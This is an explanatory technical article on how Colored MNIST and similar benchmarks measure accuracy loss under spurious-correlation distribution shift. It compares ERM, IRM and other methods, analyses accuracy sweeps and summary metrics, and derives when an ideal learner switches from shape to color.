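# How Colored MNIST and Similar Benchmarks Measure the Loss of Accuracy as Distribution Shift Grows

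## How Colored MNIST is built and what it measures

Colored MNIST is a synthetic dataset of handwritten digits, colored red or green, for studying how a machine-learning model behaves when its test data differ from its training data. In the training images, color predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, but in the test images, color usually indicates the wrong label. A model that relied on color in training therefore does badly on the test images, while one that relied on shape does about as well as before. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset to test a new training method, and it has since become a common benchmark.

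A short program generates the images, with settings that control how strongly color is linked to label. Researchers can change that link by a known amount, train or test again, and plot accuracy against the size of the change. With ordinary photographs, nobody knows exactly how strong such a link is or how to set it.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and outputs a label. Most classifiers are trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the model to make its average error over all the training data as small as possible. The theory behind ERM assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of test examples the model labels correctly under such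 a shift.

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what can go wrong. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. The link between pasture and "cow" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. A single set of photographs is not enough to identify it as spurious, because that judgment depends on what one expects in other places and times.

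Practitioners usually check a model by setting aside a random part of their data, training on the rest and measuring accuracy on the part they set aside. This check does not expose the problem here. Because the split is random, the held-out photographs contain the same share of pastures as the training photographs, so the landscape classifier still scores well. The digits in MNIST, the standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, originally came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which discarded the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

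The alternative is to keep the sources separate. An environment is a dataset collected or generated under one fixed set of conditions. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Colored MNIST imitates this situation with digits.

### The recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues make three environments out of MNIST, two for training and one for testing. Every image goes through the same steps:

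1. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the preliminary label 1.
2. With probability 0.25 the program flips this label. The result is the final label, the one that counts in training and in scoring.
3. The program copies the final label and flips the copy with probability *p*. This gives a color code.
4. Code 1 turns the digit red, and code 0 turns it green.

The 25% in step 2 is the label noise, the probability that the label disagrees with the digit's shape. The *p* in step 3 is the color flip rate, the probability that the color disagrees with the label. Only the flip rate differs between environments. It is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments (p_train) and 0.9 in the test environment (p_test).

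A handwritten 7 has the preliminary label 1, which label noise flips to 0 one time in four. If that happens in the training environment with flip rate 0.1, the color code starts as a copy of the 0 and stays 0 nine times in ten, which makes the digit green. The model then trains on a green 7 labeled 0, whose label it could predict correctly from color but not from shape. In the test environment, the same 7 with the label 0 is red nine times in ten. Color then gives the wrong answer because red went with label 1 in training, and shape is still wrong because the label is still flipped.

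The green version of this 7 is an aligned image, meaning that its color agrees with its label under the training rule. The red version is a conflicting image. Multiplying the probabilities gives the expected make-up of 1,000 images in each environment:

| What agrees with the label | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 600 | 675 | 75 |
| Shape only | 150 | 75 | 675 |
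| Color only | 200 | 225 | 25 |
| Neither | 50 | 25 | 225 |

The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in both training sets and the test set. Its color agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set.

Because the program draws the color from the noisy label rather than from the digit, the color tends to flip when the label flips. The color therefore carries information about the label errors that the digit's shape does not. If the program drew the color from the preliminary label instead, the color would be only a noisy copy of the digit's class. A model that could already read the digit would gain nothing from the color, so training would do much less to favor using it.

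### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments. They compared ERM with their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes predictors whose best final layer differs between training environments. As a control, they also used ERM on grayscale versions of the same images to measure the accuracy possible from shape alone. The figures are mean accuracies in percent, with standard deviations, over ten runs of each experiment.

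| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM, grayscale control | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy in the test column should be judged against 75%, because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit and even a model that reads every digit perfectly gets those wrong. The grayscale control comes within two points of this ceiling, which means the networks have no trouble recognizing the shapes.

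ERM's test accuracy of 17.1% is far below the roughly 50% that a model would score if it had learned nothing, which is evidence that it depends systematically on color. A rule that used only color would score 85% over the two training environments and 10% at test. The ERM networks score slightly above both figures. The higher test score suggests that shape still has some influence. The higher training score probably comes from memorizing individual images, since no rule based only on the digit's class and its color can beat 85% there.

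IRM closes most of the gap, though perhaps less than Arjovsky and colleagues suggest. They write that the grayscale control outperforms IRM "only slightly", but it scores six points higher at test. IRM also loses about four points between training and test, whereas a predictor that ignored color would lose none. They acknowledge that the IRM model is not perfectly invariant, and suspect this is because there are too few examples at the extremes of the model's output.

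On new images from the training environments, a model that uses only color scores 85%, and one that recognizes shape perfectly scores 75%. An ordinary held-out set would therefore rank these models in the wrong order. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested trained models on Colored MNIST in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found that those with higher accuracy on held-out data like the training data tended to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. So anyone who picks the model with the best held-out score is likely to pick one that relies heavily on color.

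ERM does its job when it relies on color, because color is the better predictor in the training data. Color is the "wrong" answer only because the benchmark's designer chose to reverse its relationship with the label in the test data, and the only trace of that choice in the training data is the small difference between flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1. Ye and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which every training image with one label is red and every image with the other label is blue. The data then fit both telling digits apart and telling colors apart, so no training method can reliably identify the intended task without outside knowledge. The 2019 test score therefore measures whether a method can use the small difference in flip rates, and is a poor measure of how well the method recognizes digits.

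### Settings that can change, and two ways to sweep them

The 2019 experiment fixes label noise, p_train, p_test and the number of training images at one value each, so it gives a single point. Each setting can vary independently of the others, which makes it possible to plot a curve.

The flip rate makes a good horizontal axis for such a curve because equal steps in it produce equal changes in the data, which is seldom true of a severity scale for blur or bad weather. Ye and colleagues treat the flip rate as a continuous setting from 0 to 1 and consider how the values of a feature computed from the image are distributed for a given label. They prove that the distance between a feature's distributions in two environments is proportional to the difference in flip rates. This distance is total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions, and it is zero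 for a feature that ignores color. The same proof gives a measure of how far a method has to extrapolate. The two training environments in the 2019 version have flip rates 0.1 apart, and the test environment is 0.8 from the farther of them, so a feature's largest distance between environments is eight times as large when the test environment is included.

There are two basic ways to draw an accuracy curve. In a test-side sweep, the experimenter evaluates one trained model on a series of test sets with different values of p_test. The model's prediction for any particular image stays the same, and only the mix of aligned and conflicting images changes. In a training-side sweep, the experimenter trains a new model at each value of p_train and evaluates all of them on the same test set. This curve shows how dependence on color grows as the training correlation gets stronger. It can also show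 a sudden collapse in accuracy caused by a change in what the models learn, which a test-side sweep cannot show because the model is never retrained.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) vary how strongly color correlates with digit in the training data, using a version of the dataset with ten digit classes. Their test set contains every combination of digit and color equally often. When 95% of training images have the color associated with their digit, ordinary training reaches 77.6% accuracy on the test set. Accuracy falls to 62.3%, 50.3% and 35.3% as that share rises to 98%, 99% and 99.5%. Training on data without the color bias gives 96.4%, so nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from the correlation.

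*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports a quite different curve for worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and color the model handles worst. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 30.9% when color and label correlate at 80% in training, and 7.8%, 10.1% and 8.5% at 90%, 95% and 99%. Nearly all of the drop occurs by 90%, which is below the lowest correlation that Nam and colleagues tested. Average accuracy in the same experiment rises from 31.9% at 90% to 50.7% at 99%, so the averages alone could suggest that a stronger spurious correlation does no harm.

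Some experiments change the training and test flip rates together. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a two-class analogue of Colored MNIST in which color agrees with the label at some rate in training and disagrees at the same rate at test. As the rate rises from 0.5 to 0.98, ERM's OOD accuracy falls to 14%, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85%. ERM's accuracy falls both because the model depends more on color and because the same dependence causes more errors at test. These two effects cannot be separated using the accuracy curve.

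Accuracy on Colored MNIST also depends on the number of training images. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM reaches an OOD accuracy of 69% with 500 training images and 90% with 2,000, while the grayscale control rises from 82% to 93%. Much of the shortfall with few images is therefore unrelated to color, and only the gap to the control (13 points at 500 images, 3 at 2,000) is evidence of the shortcut. Without the control, a small-sample effect could be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

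### Different datasets under the same name

The dataset in that last experiment cannot be the one from 2019, because scores of 90% or more are impossible on test data with 25% label noise. Experiments often use a version other than the 2019 one. The names "Colored MNIST", "ColorMNIST" and "CMNIST" refer to a family of datasets, and results from different members are comparable only if the settings match.

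The ten-class version by Nam and colleagues is the most likely to cause confusion, because a flip rate of 0.9 means something different there than in the two-class dataset. Its labels are clean, and each digit has its own color. The test set pairs every digit with every color equally often, so only one test image in ten is aligned and the flip rate is 0.9. With ten colors, this is the neutral value, at which color and digit are uncorrelated. In the two-class dataset, the neutral value is 0.5, and a flip rate of 0.9 reverses the correlation, which makes color misleading.

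Recent two-class versions stay closer to the original but change the training setup. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the 25% label noise but uses a single training environment with flip rate 0.1, which removes the variation between environments that IRM depends on. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single training set, with flip rate 0.2, and adds a validation set of 10,000 images in which color and label are unrelated. It gives the red-to-green ratio for class 1 at test as 0:1, but an earlier paper from the same group, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), gives 9:1, so the 0:1 looks like a misprint. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) drops the label noise and states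 that its task differs from the 2019 one.

| Source | Labels | p_train | p_test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | two classes, 25% noise | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.9 (reversed) |
| *Shortcut Invariance* | two classes, 25% noise | 0.1 | 0.9 (reversed) |
| Jo and colleagues | two classes, 25% noise | 0.2 | 0.9 (reversed) |
| *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment* | clean | 0.15 | 0.85 (reversed) |
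| Nam and colleagues | ten classes, clean | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 or 0.005 | 0.9 (neutral) |

A table of flip rates cannot show some other changes. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) colors the background instead of the digit, with a training correlation of 99%. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), the flip rate changes partway through the training data, and only the IRM baseline receives information about where the change occurs.

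Scores can differ even when papers use the same settings. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use the original environments and label noise, and their ERM model averages 33.0% at test, almost twice the 2019 figure. Jo and colleagues, with a slightly different training set, get 12.9%. Medina and colleagues trained a much larger network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, and chose when to stop training by a criterion that includes worst-group accuracy. Either choice could account for the difference. Their IRM result of 65.1% is close to the 2019 result of 66.9%, so ERM accuracy seems to vary more between papers than IRM accuracy, and a method's reported gain over ERM depends a good deal on which paper's ERM result is used as the baseline.

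## Changing the test correlation while the model stays fixed

Changing the test correlation changes only the proportions of aligned and conflicting images. Plotted against the proportion of aligned images, the fixed model's accuracy is therefore a straight line, determined by its accuracy on aligned images and its accuracy on conflicting images.

Call the model's accuracy on aligned images A and its accuracy on conflicting images C. A test set with color flip rate p_test contains a share 1 − p_test of aligned images and a share p_test of conflicting ones, so

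accuracy = (1 − p_test) × A + p_test × C.

The line starts at A when every image is aligned and ends at C when every image is conflicting, so its slope is C − A. Each step of 0.1 in p_test changes accuracy by the same amount, regardless of how the model works internally. If accuracy drops suddenly in a test-side plot, something other than the mix of images has changed.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced a family of training methods called REx, gives the general form of this fact: a model's average loss is linear in the data distribution. Its loss on a mixture of two datasets is therefore the average of its losses on each, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The same is true of its accuracy.

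### Three classifiers and a real one

The table applies the identity to three hypothetical classifiers on the 2019 dataset, where a quarter of the labels do not match the digit, and gives all figures as percentages. The mixed classifier classifies a random 90% of images by color and the other 10% by shape. Its A is therefore 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 75 = 97.5, and its C is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 75 = 7.5.

| Classifier | A | C | p_test = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
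|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Mixed | 97.5 | 7.5 | 88.5 | 79.5 | 52.5 | 16.5 |

The mixed classifier imitates a trained network's accuracy well. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained an ERM model on the 2019 recipe and measured 88.6%, 79.7% and 16.4% at flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A line through the first and last of these predicts 79.6% at 0.2, which is 0.1 points below the measured value. They tested four other training methods at the same flip rates, and for each one the middle value is within about 0.2 points of the corresponding line. A network that follows color except when the digit is unusually clear could have the same A and C, and therefore the same curve, so these results don't show that the network follows color on a random nine images in ten.

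The slope measures how much a model depends on color. For IRMv1, the practical version of IRM behind the 2019 results, Bae and colleagues' figures imply a slope of about −6 points over the full range of flip rates. When they halved the training data, the slope steepened to about −18 points, but accuracy at p_test = 0.1 rose slightly, from 71.4% to 73.2%. Choosing between the two models by held-out accuracy would therefore again have picked the one that depends more on color.

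Since the curve is a straight line, the accuracies at the two training flip rates also predict accuracy on the reversed test set. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 takes eight steps of 0.1, so the prediction is eight times the accuracy at 0.2 minus seven times the accuracy at 0.1. For the ERM model this gives 17.4%, against a measured 16.4%. An error of 0.1 points in the accuracy at 0.2 becomes an error of 0.8 points in the prediction. Any difference in loss between the training environments also becomes much larger when the shift continues in the same direction, so REx reduces these differences during training.

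### What bends the line

The identity assumes that the images within each group keep the same distribution while the group sizes change. Colored MNIST meets this condition because the program flips the color regardless of the digit or whether the label is wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that digit shapes and label frequencies are the same in every environment. The identity also assumes that the model's prediction for one image does not depend on the other test images, which rules out models that adapt to each test batch.

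Accuracy no longer follows a straight line when the images contain a second misleading feature. Bae and colleagues added a small patch to one of two corners of the image, with the choice of corner linked to the label just as color is. At test, color and patch each disagree with the label at the same rate p, independently of each other. Both features agree with the label in a fraction (1 − p)² of images, exactly one does in 2p(1 − p), and neither does in p², so accuracy is a quadratic function of p. IRMv1 scored 93.5%, 86.4% and 13.4% at p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A straight line through the first and last points would give 83.5% at p = 0.2, nearly three points too low.

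Solving for the accuracy on each kind of image helps explain the bend. Accuracy is close to 100% when color and patch are both right, 70% when they disagree, and 0% when both are wrong. We would expect this from a model that follows color and patch when they agree and otherwise uses shape, which can be right at most 75% of the time.

The line also bends if A or C changes along the sweep. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* constructs tests in which a minority group's images differ from its training images, and methods designed only to handle changes in group proportions fail on them. If such a difference grew with p_test, C would fall and the curve would steepen. Sweeps that add noise to the images change every group this way, so their accuracy usually declines along a curve.

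The choice of horizontal axis can make a straight line look curved. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to measure the severity of some shifts. In one example, a fixed model predicts disease while hospitals change how often they order a laboratory test for sick and for healthy patients, and the model's expected loss forms a curved surface over those two changes. The Colored MNIST line becomes an S-curve when plotted against log-odds. The curve is about five times as steep at p_test = 0.5 as at 0.05, so readers could easily mistake its steep middle for a threshold.

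### A sweep with 19 test sets

In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that using a single test environment can make a model look invariant when it isn't. They trained models on the usual two environments and tested each at 19 flip rates, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For each method, they reported the average accuracy across the 19 rates and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, both averaged over ten runs.

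By the identity, the average should be (A + C)/2, because the 19 flip rates are symmetric around 0.5. The gap should be 0.9 times the difference between A and C, because the lowest and highest flip rates are 0.9 apart. The average and the gap together determine the two values, but not which of them is A and which is C. The ranking in the next section shows which is larger for IRM-Game. The table's values for IRMv1 rest on the assumption that accuracy falls as p_test rises, as it did for Bae and colleagues.

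| Method | Average | Gap | Implied A | Implied C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2 | 90.7 | 99.6 | −1.2 |
| IRMv1, original full-batch training | 67.1 | 3.4 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| IRM-Game, original full-batch training | 65.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 | 70.6 |
| Grayscale control | 73.4 | 0.3 | 73.4 | 73.4 |

ERM's implied C is negative, which is impossible for an accuracy. Its mean gap over ten runs is also above 90 points, the most any line can produce, but only by about one standard error (the standard deviation between runs was 2.1 points). This ERM model is effectively the pure color classifier, which has an average of 50 and a gap of 90. Bae and colleagues' ERM model used shape a little more, and its line implies an average of 52.5 and a gap of 81.

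The grayscale control receives no color information, so its true gap is zero and the reported 0.3 points must be sampling noise. If each of the 19 test sets were a fresh sample of 10,000 images, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.6 points. The test sets therefore probably share most of their images and label errors, which is good practice because it isolates the effect of color.

The same check fails for two other datasets in the paper. ERM averages 41.1% on Colored-Object, which links the color in an image to the object in it. Because C cannot be below zero, the gap can be at most 74 points with that average, but the reported gap is 86.4. On CIFAR-MNIST, which pairs photographs with digits, the limit is 73 and the reported gap is 85.5. Either something besides the mix of images changes between those test sets or the figures contain an error.

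### Why the ranking reverses

Zhang and colleagues found that IRM-Game did best at the conventional test setting of p_test = 0.9, followed by Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across training environments, and then IRMv1. When p_test was below about 0.4, they found the opposite order.

The implied values of A and C explain the reversal. IRMv1 declines slightly as p_test rises, from 69% to 65%, while IRM-Game climbs from 61% to 71%. IRM-Game depends on color more than IRMv1 does, but in the opposite direction, so it does better when color contradicts the training rule. It appears to have overcorrected. A test at 0.9 consists mostly of conflicting images and counts this as success. (With smaller training batches, IRM-Game's gap shrinks to 1.7 points and most of the problem disappears.)

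Two straight lines cross at most once, so A and C settle every comparison between two models. A model that is better on both kinds of image wins at every flip rate. If model 1 is better on aligned images and model 2 on conflicting ones, they tie at

p_test = (A₁ − A₂) / [(A₁ − A₂) + (C₂ − C₁)].

IRMv1 and IRM-Game are equally accurate at a test correlation of about 0.6. IRM-Game is more accurate above that value and IRMv1 below it, so the choice between them depends on how much weight each kind of image deserves. Adding more test sets between the two ends cannot settle that question.

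Accuracy on a single reversed test set can be very misleading. In an extreme case, a classifier that reads color backwards, labeling red digits 0 and green digits 1, scores 90% at p_test = 0.9. That is 15 points above the supposed optimum of 75%, which is a ceiling only for models that ignore color. At p_test = 0.5, color carries no information about the label, so 75% is the ceiling for any rule based on shape and color.

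### What each summary hides

| Summary | In terms of A and C | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at p_test = 0.9 | 0.1 × A + 0.9 × C | Poor accuracy on aligned images; use of color in reverse |
| Average over a symmetric sweep | (A + C)/2 | Dependence on color |
| Best-to-worst gap, 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.9 × the difference between A and C | The level of accuracy; the direction of the dependence |
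| Worst-group accuracy | No higher than the smaller of A and C | Accuracy on every other group |

A pure color classifier averages 50%, the same as random guessing. Random guessing also gets a perfect gap of zero, so the gap means little without the average. The gap also depends on the range of the sweep. Bae and colleagues swept from 0.1 to 0.9, which would make the same model's gap one ninth smaller than in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues. The signed slope C − A doesn't depend on the range and preserves the direction.

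Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the mix of images that would hurt it most. Since accuracy is linear in the proportions, the worst mix always consists of a single group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses this fact to design its training objective. If only the flip rate can change, the worst-case accuracy is the smaller of A and C. Worst-group accuracy also splits the images by label. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) calls it the most common metric for this kind of robustness.

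That makes four groups in Colored MNIST, and the extra split can reveal problems that the line doesn't show. Suppose a classifier ignores color and reads every digit correctly, but predicts 0 for one in five of the high digits. It gets 80% of the images labeled 0 right and 60% of those labeled 1. Its line is flat at 70% and its gap is zero, but its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) distinguishes the worst group, which depends on the model, from the minority group, which depends only on the training data. They are usually the same, because models tend to fail on images that were rare in training. IRM-Game is probably an exception, since it does worse on the aligned images that made up most of its training data. *Out of Spuriousity* also reports the difference between accuracy on the official test set and accuracy on a balanced one. In the 2019 version of Colored MNIST,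 that difference is 0.4 × (C − A), so its sign shows which group the model classifies more accurately. But if the official test set is balanced, the difference is zero for every model.

### How sampling error enters

All of these summaries depend on estimates of A and C, and a test set at one end of a sweep gives a poor estimate of one of them. At p_test = 0.05, a test set of 10,000 images has only about 500 conflicting ones. If the model gets 35 of those right, C is 7%, with a 95% Wilson score interval from 5.1% to 9.6%. The subgroup-analysis toolbox *meval* (2025) uses this type of interval for accuracy. Testing on 5,000 aligned and 5,000 conflicting images would cut the standard error of C to about a third and give the whole line of accuracy against p_test from one test set.

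Some researchers who cannot generate new test data reweight the data they have. To estimate accuracy at 0.9 from images generated at 0.1, they must give each conflicting image a weight of 9 and each aligned image a weight of 1/9. The conflicting images, which are one tenth of the data, then carry nine tenths of the total weight. Thams and colleagues warn that such estimates can have extreme variance when the shift is large, and they develop an approximation for small shifts that avoids the weights.

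Noise also widens the best-to-worst gap by raising the best result and lowering the worst. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 equal groups and examined six common summaries of how much a model's performance differs between groups. All six overstated the differences, even when the model was equally accurate for every group, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. They correct the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error of the group results. An easier remedy in a correlation sweep is to choose two flip rates in advance and report the signed difference in accuracy between them. Noise is then as likely to shrink the difference as to enlarge it.

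Worst-group accuracy is biased in the other direction, since the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. With four groups of 2,500 images and a true accuracy of 75% in each, the lowest result will average about 74%, so the error is small. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of photographs redrawn in different visual styles, includes experiments with 12 classes and 12 styles, or 144 groups. If each group had 50 test images and a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest result would usually be below 60%. *Stylized Meta-Album* therefore proposes choosing between models by their average accuracy on several of the worst groups, but it still uses the single worst group for the final evaluation so that its results can be compared with earlier work.

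## Why an ideal learner switches from shape to color at one correlation strength

In a training-side sweep, the model can change from one point of the curve to the next. The best possible classifier for each training set gives a baseline for the curve. This ideal learner uses the exact probabilities behind the data to pick the more likely label for each image. In Colored MNIST, it classifies either every image by shape or every image by color, and a tiny change in p_train can switch it from one rule to the other.

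### Adding the evidence from shape and color

The program chooses the color based on the final label, not the digit, so color and shape are independent among images with the same label. When two features are independent in this way, Bayes' rule lets us multiply the odds that each one gives for a label, or equivalently add the log-odds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses the same sum to combine a stable feature with an unstable one, but subtracts a constant to correct for one label being more common than the other. This constant is close to zero in Colored MNIST because the two labels are about equally common.

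Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images, which gives odds of 3 to 1. Color agrees in a share 1 − p_train of them. Counting a term as positive when the feature points to label 1 and negative when it points to label 0,

log-odds of label 1 = ± log(0.75/0.25) ± log((1 − p_train)/p_train).

If shape and color indicate the same label, the ideal learner predicts that label. If they disagree, it follows the one with the larger term. The shape term is always 1.10 (in natural logarithms), and the color term grows as p_train falls. The two terms are equal at p_train = 0.25, the label-noise rate. Below that value, the learner follows color whenever shape and color disagree.

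Real networks sometimes add up evidence in a similar way. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined a network trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network's raw score for the whole picture was close to the sum of its raw scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This doesn't mean the network gives each term its ideal weight.

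### The step in the curve

If every model in the sweep is tested on the same test set, with p_test = 0.9, the ideal learner's test accuracy is 10% while p_train is below 0.25. It jumps to 75% at 0.25 and stays there until 0.75, where it jumps to 90%. Above 0.75, color usually contradicts the label in training too, so the ideal learner predicts the opposite of the label that color suggests, which also works on this test set.

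| p_train | Rule of the ideal learner | Training accuracy (%) | Accuracy at p_test = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | color | 90 | 10 |
| 0.20 | color | 80 | 10 |
| 0.24 | color | 76 | 10 |
| 0.26 | shape | 75 | 75 |
| 0.50 | shape | 75 | 75 |
| 0.74 | shape | 75 | 75 |
| 0.80 | color, reversed | 80 | 90 |

Training accuracy changes slope at p_train = 0.25 but does not jump. Switching from shape to color raises accuracy on aligned images from 75% to 100% and lowers it on conflicting images from 75% to 0%. At p_train = 0.25, the training set has three aligned images for every conflicting one, so the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The test set has nine conflicting images for every aligned one, so the loss outweighs the gain.

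The height of the jump is p_test − 0.25. It is 65 points on the reversed test set, 25 points on a balanced one, and zero on a test set with p_test = 0.25. The same change in the learner can therefore look severe or go undetected, depending on the test set.

Measuring accuracy also makes the switch look more abrupt. For an image whose shape and color disagree, the ideal learner's probability that color is right is 51.4% at p_train = 0.24 and 48.7% at 0.26. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% this probability falls. The average log loss, which scores the probabilities, would change smoothly across the switch.

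With a finite sample, the switch should also be less abrupt. At p_train = 0.24, the color rule is one percentage point more accurate than the shape rule on data like the training data, and roughly 15,000 images are needed for that difference to reach two standard errors. A learner that has to estimate the probabilities will sometimes choose the less accurate rule, so an average over several runs would show a steep slope around 0.25 rather than a step.

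### What the 2019 networks did differently

The original benchmark has two equally large training environments with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, so the pooled p_train is 0.15. The color term is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, well above the 1.10 for shape, so the ideal learner follows color and scores 85% in training and 10% at test. Training on either environment alone would lead to the same rule, because both flip rates are below 0.25. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) point out in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that ERM would focus on color at this noise level even with infinite data.

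The 2019 ERM networks beat both figures, at 87.4% and 17.1%, by memorizing some training images and making some use of shape. The amount of memorization depends on the training run. Creager and colleagues got 86.3% in training and 13.8% at test with the same training procedure. In *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021), ERM's training accuracy on Colored MNIST came close to 100%, yet it had the lowest test accuracy of the methods compared. Training accuracy above 85% thus measures memorization and is a poor guide to how well the network reads digits.

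A network could in principle fit every training label using either shape or color, if it also memorized the images that the feature gets wrong. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) analyzes which feature such a network uses, based on the known tendency of gradient descent to find the solution with the smallest weights. In the 2019 data, color leaves about 7,500 of the 50,000 training images to memorize and shape leaves about 12,500, so the color classifier probably needs smaller weights. In the paper's simulations, the classifier built on the spurious feature needed larger weights than the one built on the invariant feature when labels were clean, and smaller weights once there was enough label noise. The label-noise rate therefore also matters for a network that memorizes everything, although the switch may not happen at exactly the same point as for an ideal learner.

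We can estimate how much the networks used shape from their excess accuracy at test. Suppose a network follows shape rather than color on a fraction q of the images where the two disagree. Its accuracy then rises by 65q points at test and falls by 10q points on new images from the training environments. For the 2019 networks, the extra 7.1 points at test imply a q of about 11%, and an accuracy of about 83.9% on such new images. The reported training accuracy of 87.4% is 3.5 points higher, which would correspond to about 1,750 memorized images. The run by Creager and colleagues implies a q of only 6%.

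Random departures from the color rule would also raise test accuracy above 10%, since most of the color rule's answers there are wrong. But on training-like images, they would lower accuracy more than departures that follow shape. The ERM model of Bae and colleagues, whose test-side line appeared in the previous section, scored 16.4% at p_test = 0.9. At a flip rate of 0.15, it should score about 79% if its departures were random and 84.0% if they followed shape. Its line gives 84.2%, so the departures follow shape.

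Although the ideal decision never depends on shape, a network still benefits from learning it because training usually minimizes a loss on the predicted probabilities, which do depend on shape. The ideal learner is 94% confident in color when shape agrees and 65% confident when it doesn't. Once a network has learned shape, overestimating the shape term by 0.64 is enough to reverse a decision. Errors of that size seem likely in a network that is also fitting noise.

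The shape signal can still be hard to see inside the network. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* mapped an ERM network's internal representations in two dimensions and found two clusters, one for each color. This is consistent with the color term being larger, but the clusters could easily contain a weaker shape term too.

### A sweep that changes training and test together

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates a growing shift by lowering p_train from 0.5 to 0.02 while raising p_test from 0.5 to 0.98. OOD accuracy falls gradually to 14%, rather than in the single step the derivation predicts, while training accuracy approaches 99%.

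According to the paper, shape determines the label, but a predictor that uses only shape scores about 85%, so there must be noise between shape and label. If shape were a binary feature that matched the label 85% of the time, an ideal learner would switch to color at p_train = 0.15. OOD accuracy would drop from 85% to 15% at that point, then decline gradually to 2% at the end of the sweep.

The reported 14% is higher than that, perhaps because shape is a noisy numerical score that gives much stronger evidence for some images than for others. The learner would then switch to color at different correlation strengths for different images. For a score with normally distributed noise and 85% accuracy, the ideal learner's OOD accuracy declines smoothly from 85% to about 22%. The simulation's 14% lies between the two cases. A smooth curve is compatible with the derivation, which gives a sharp step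 only when every image carries the same amount of shape evidence.

The simulation's curve combines the effects of retraining and of the harsher test. The table separates them by giving the calculated accuracy, in percent, of the ideal learner with the graded shape score for two training sets and two test sets.

| Training set | p_test = 0.7 | p_test = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| p_train = 0.3 | 79.2 | 73.9 |
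| p_train = 0.02 | 44.0 | 21.6 |

The coupled sweep includes only the top left and bottom right cells, between which accuracy falls by 57.6 points. Retraining at the stronger correlation accounts for 35.2 points if the test set stays at 0.7. Changing the test set accounts for 5.3 points if the model stays the same. The other 17.1 points arise only when both change, because a harsher test lowers accuracy more for a model that relies more on color.

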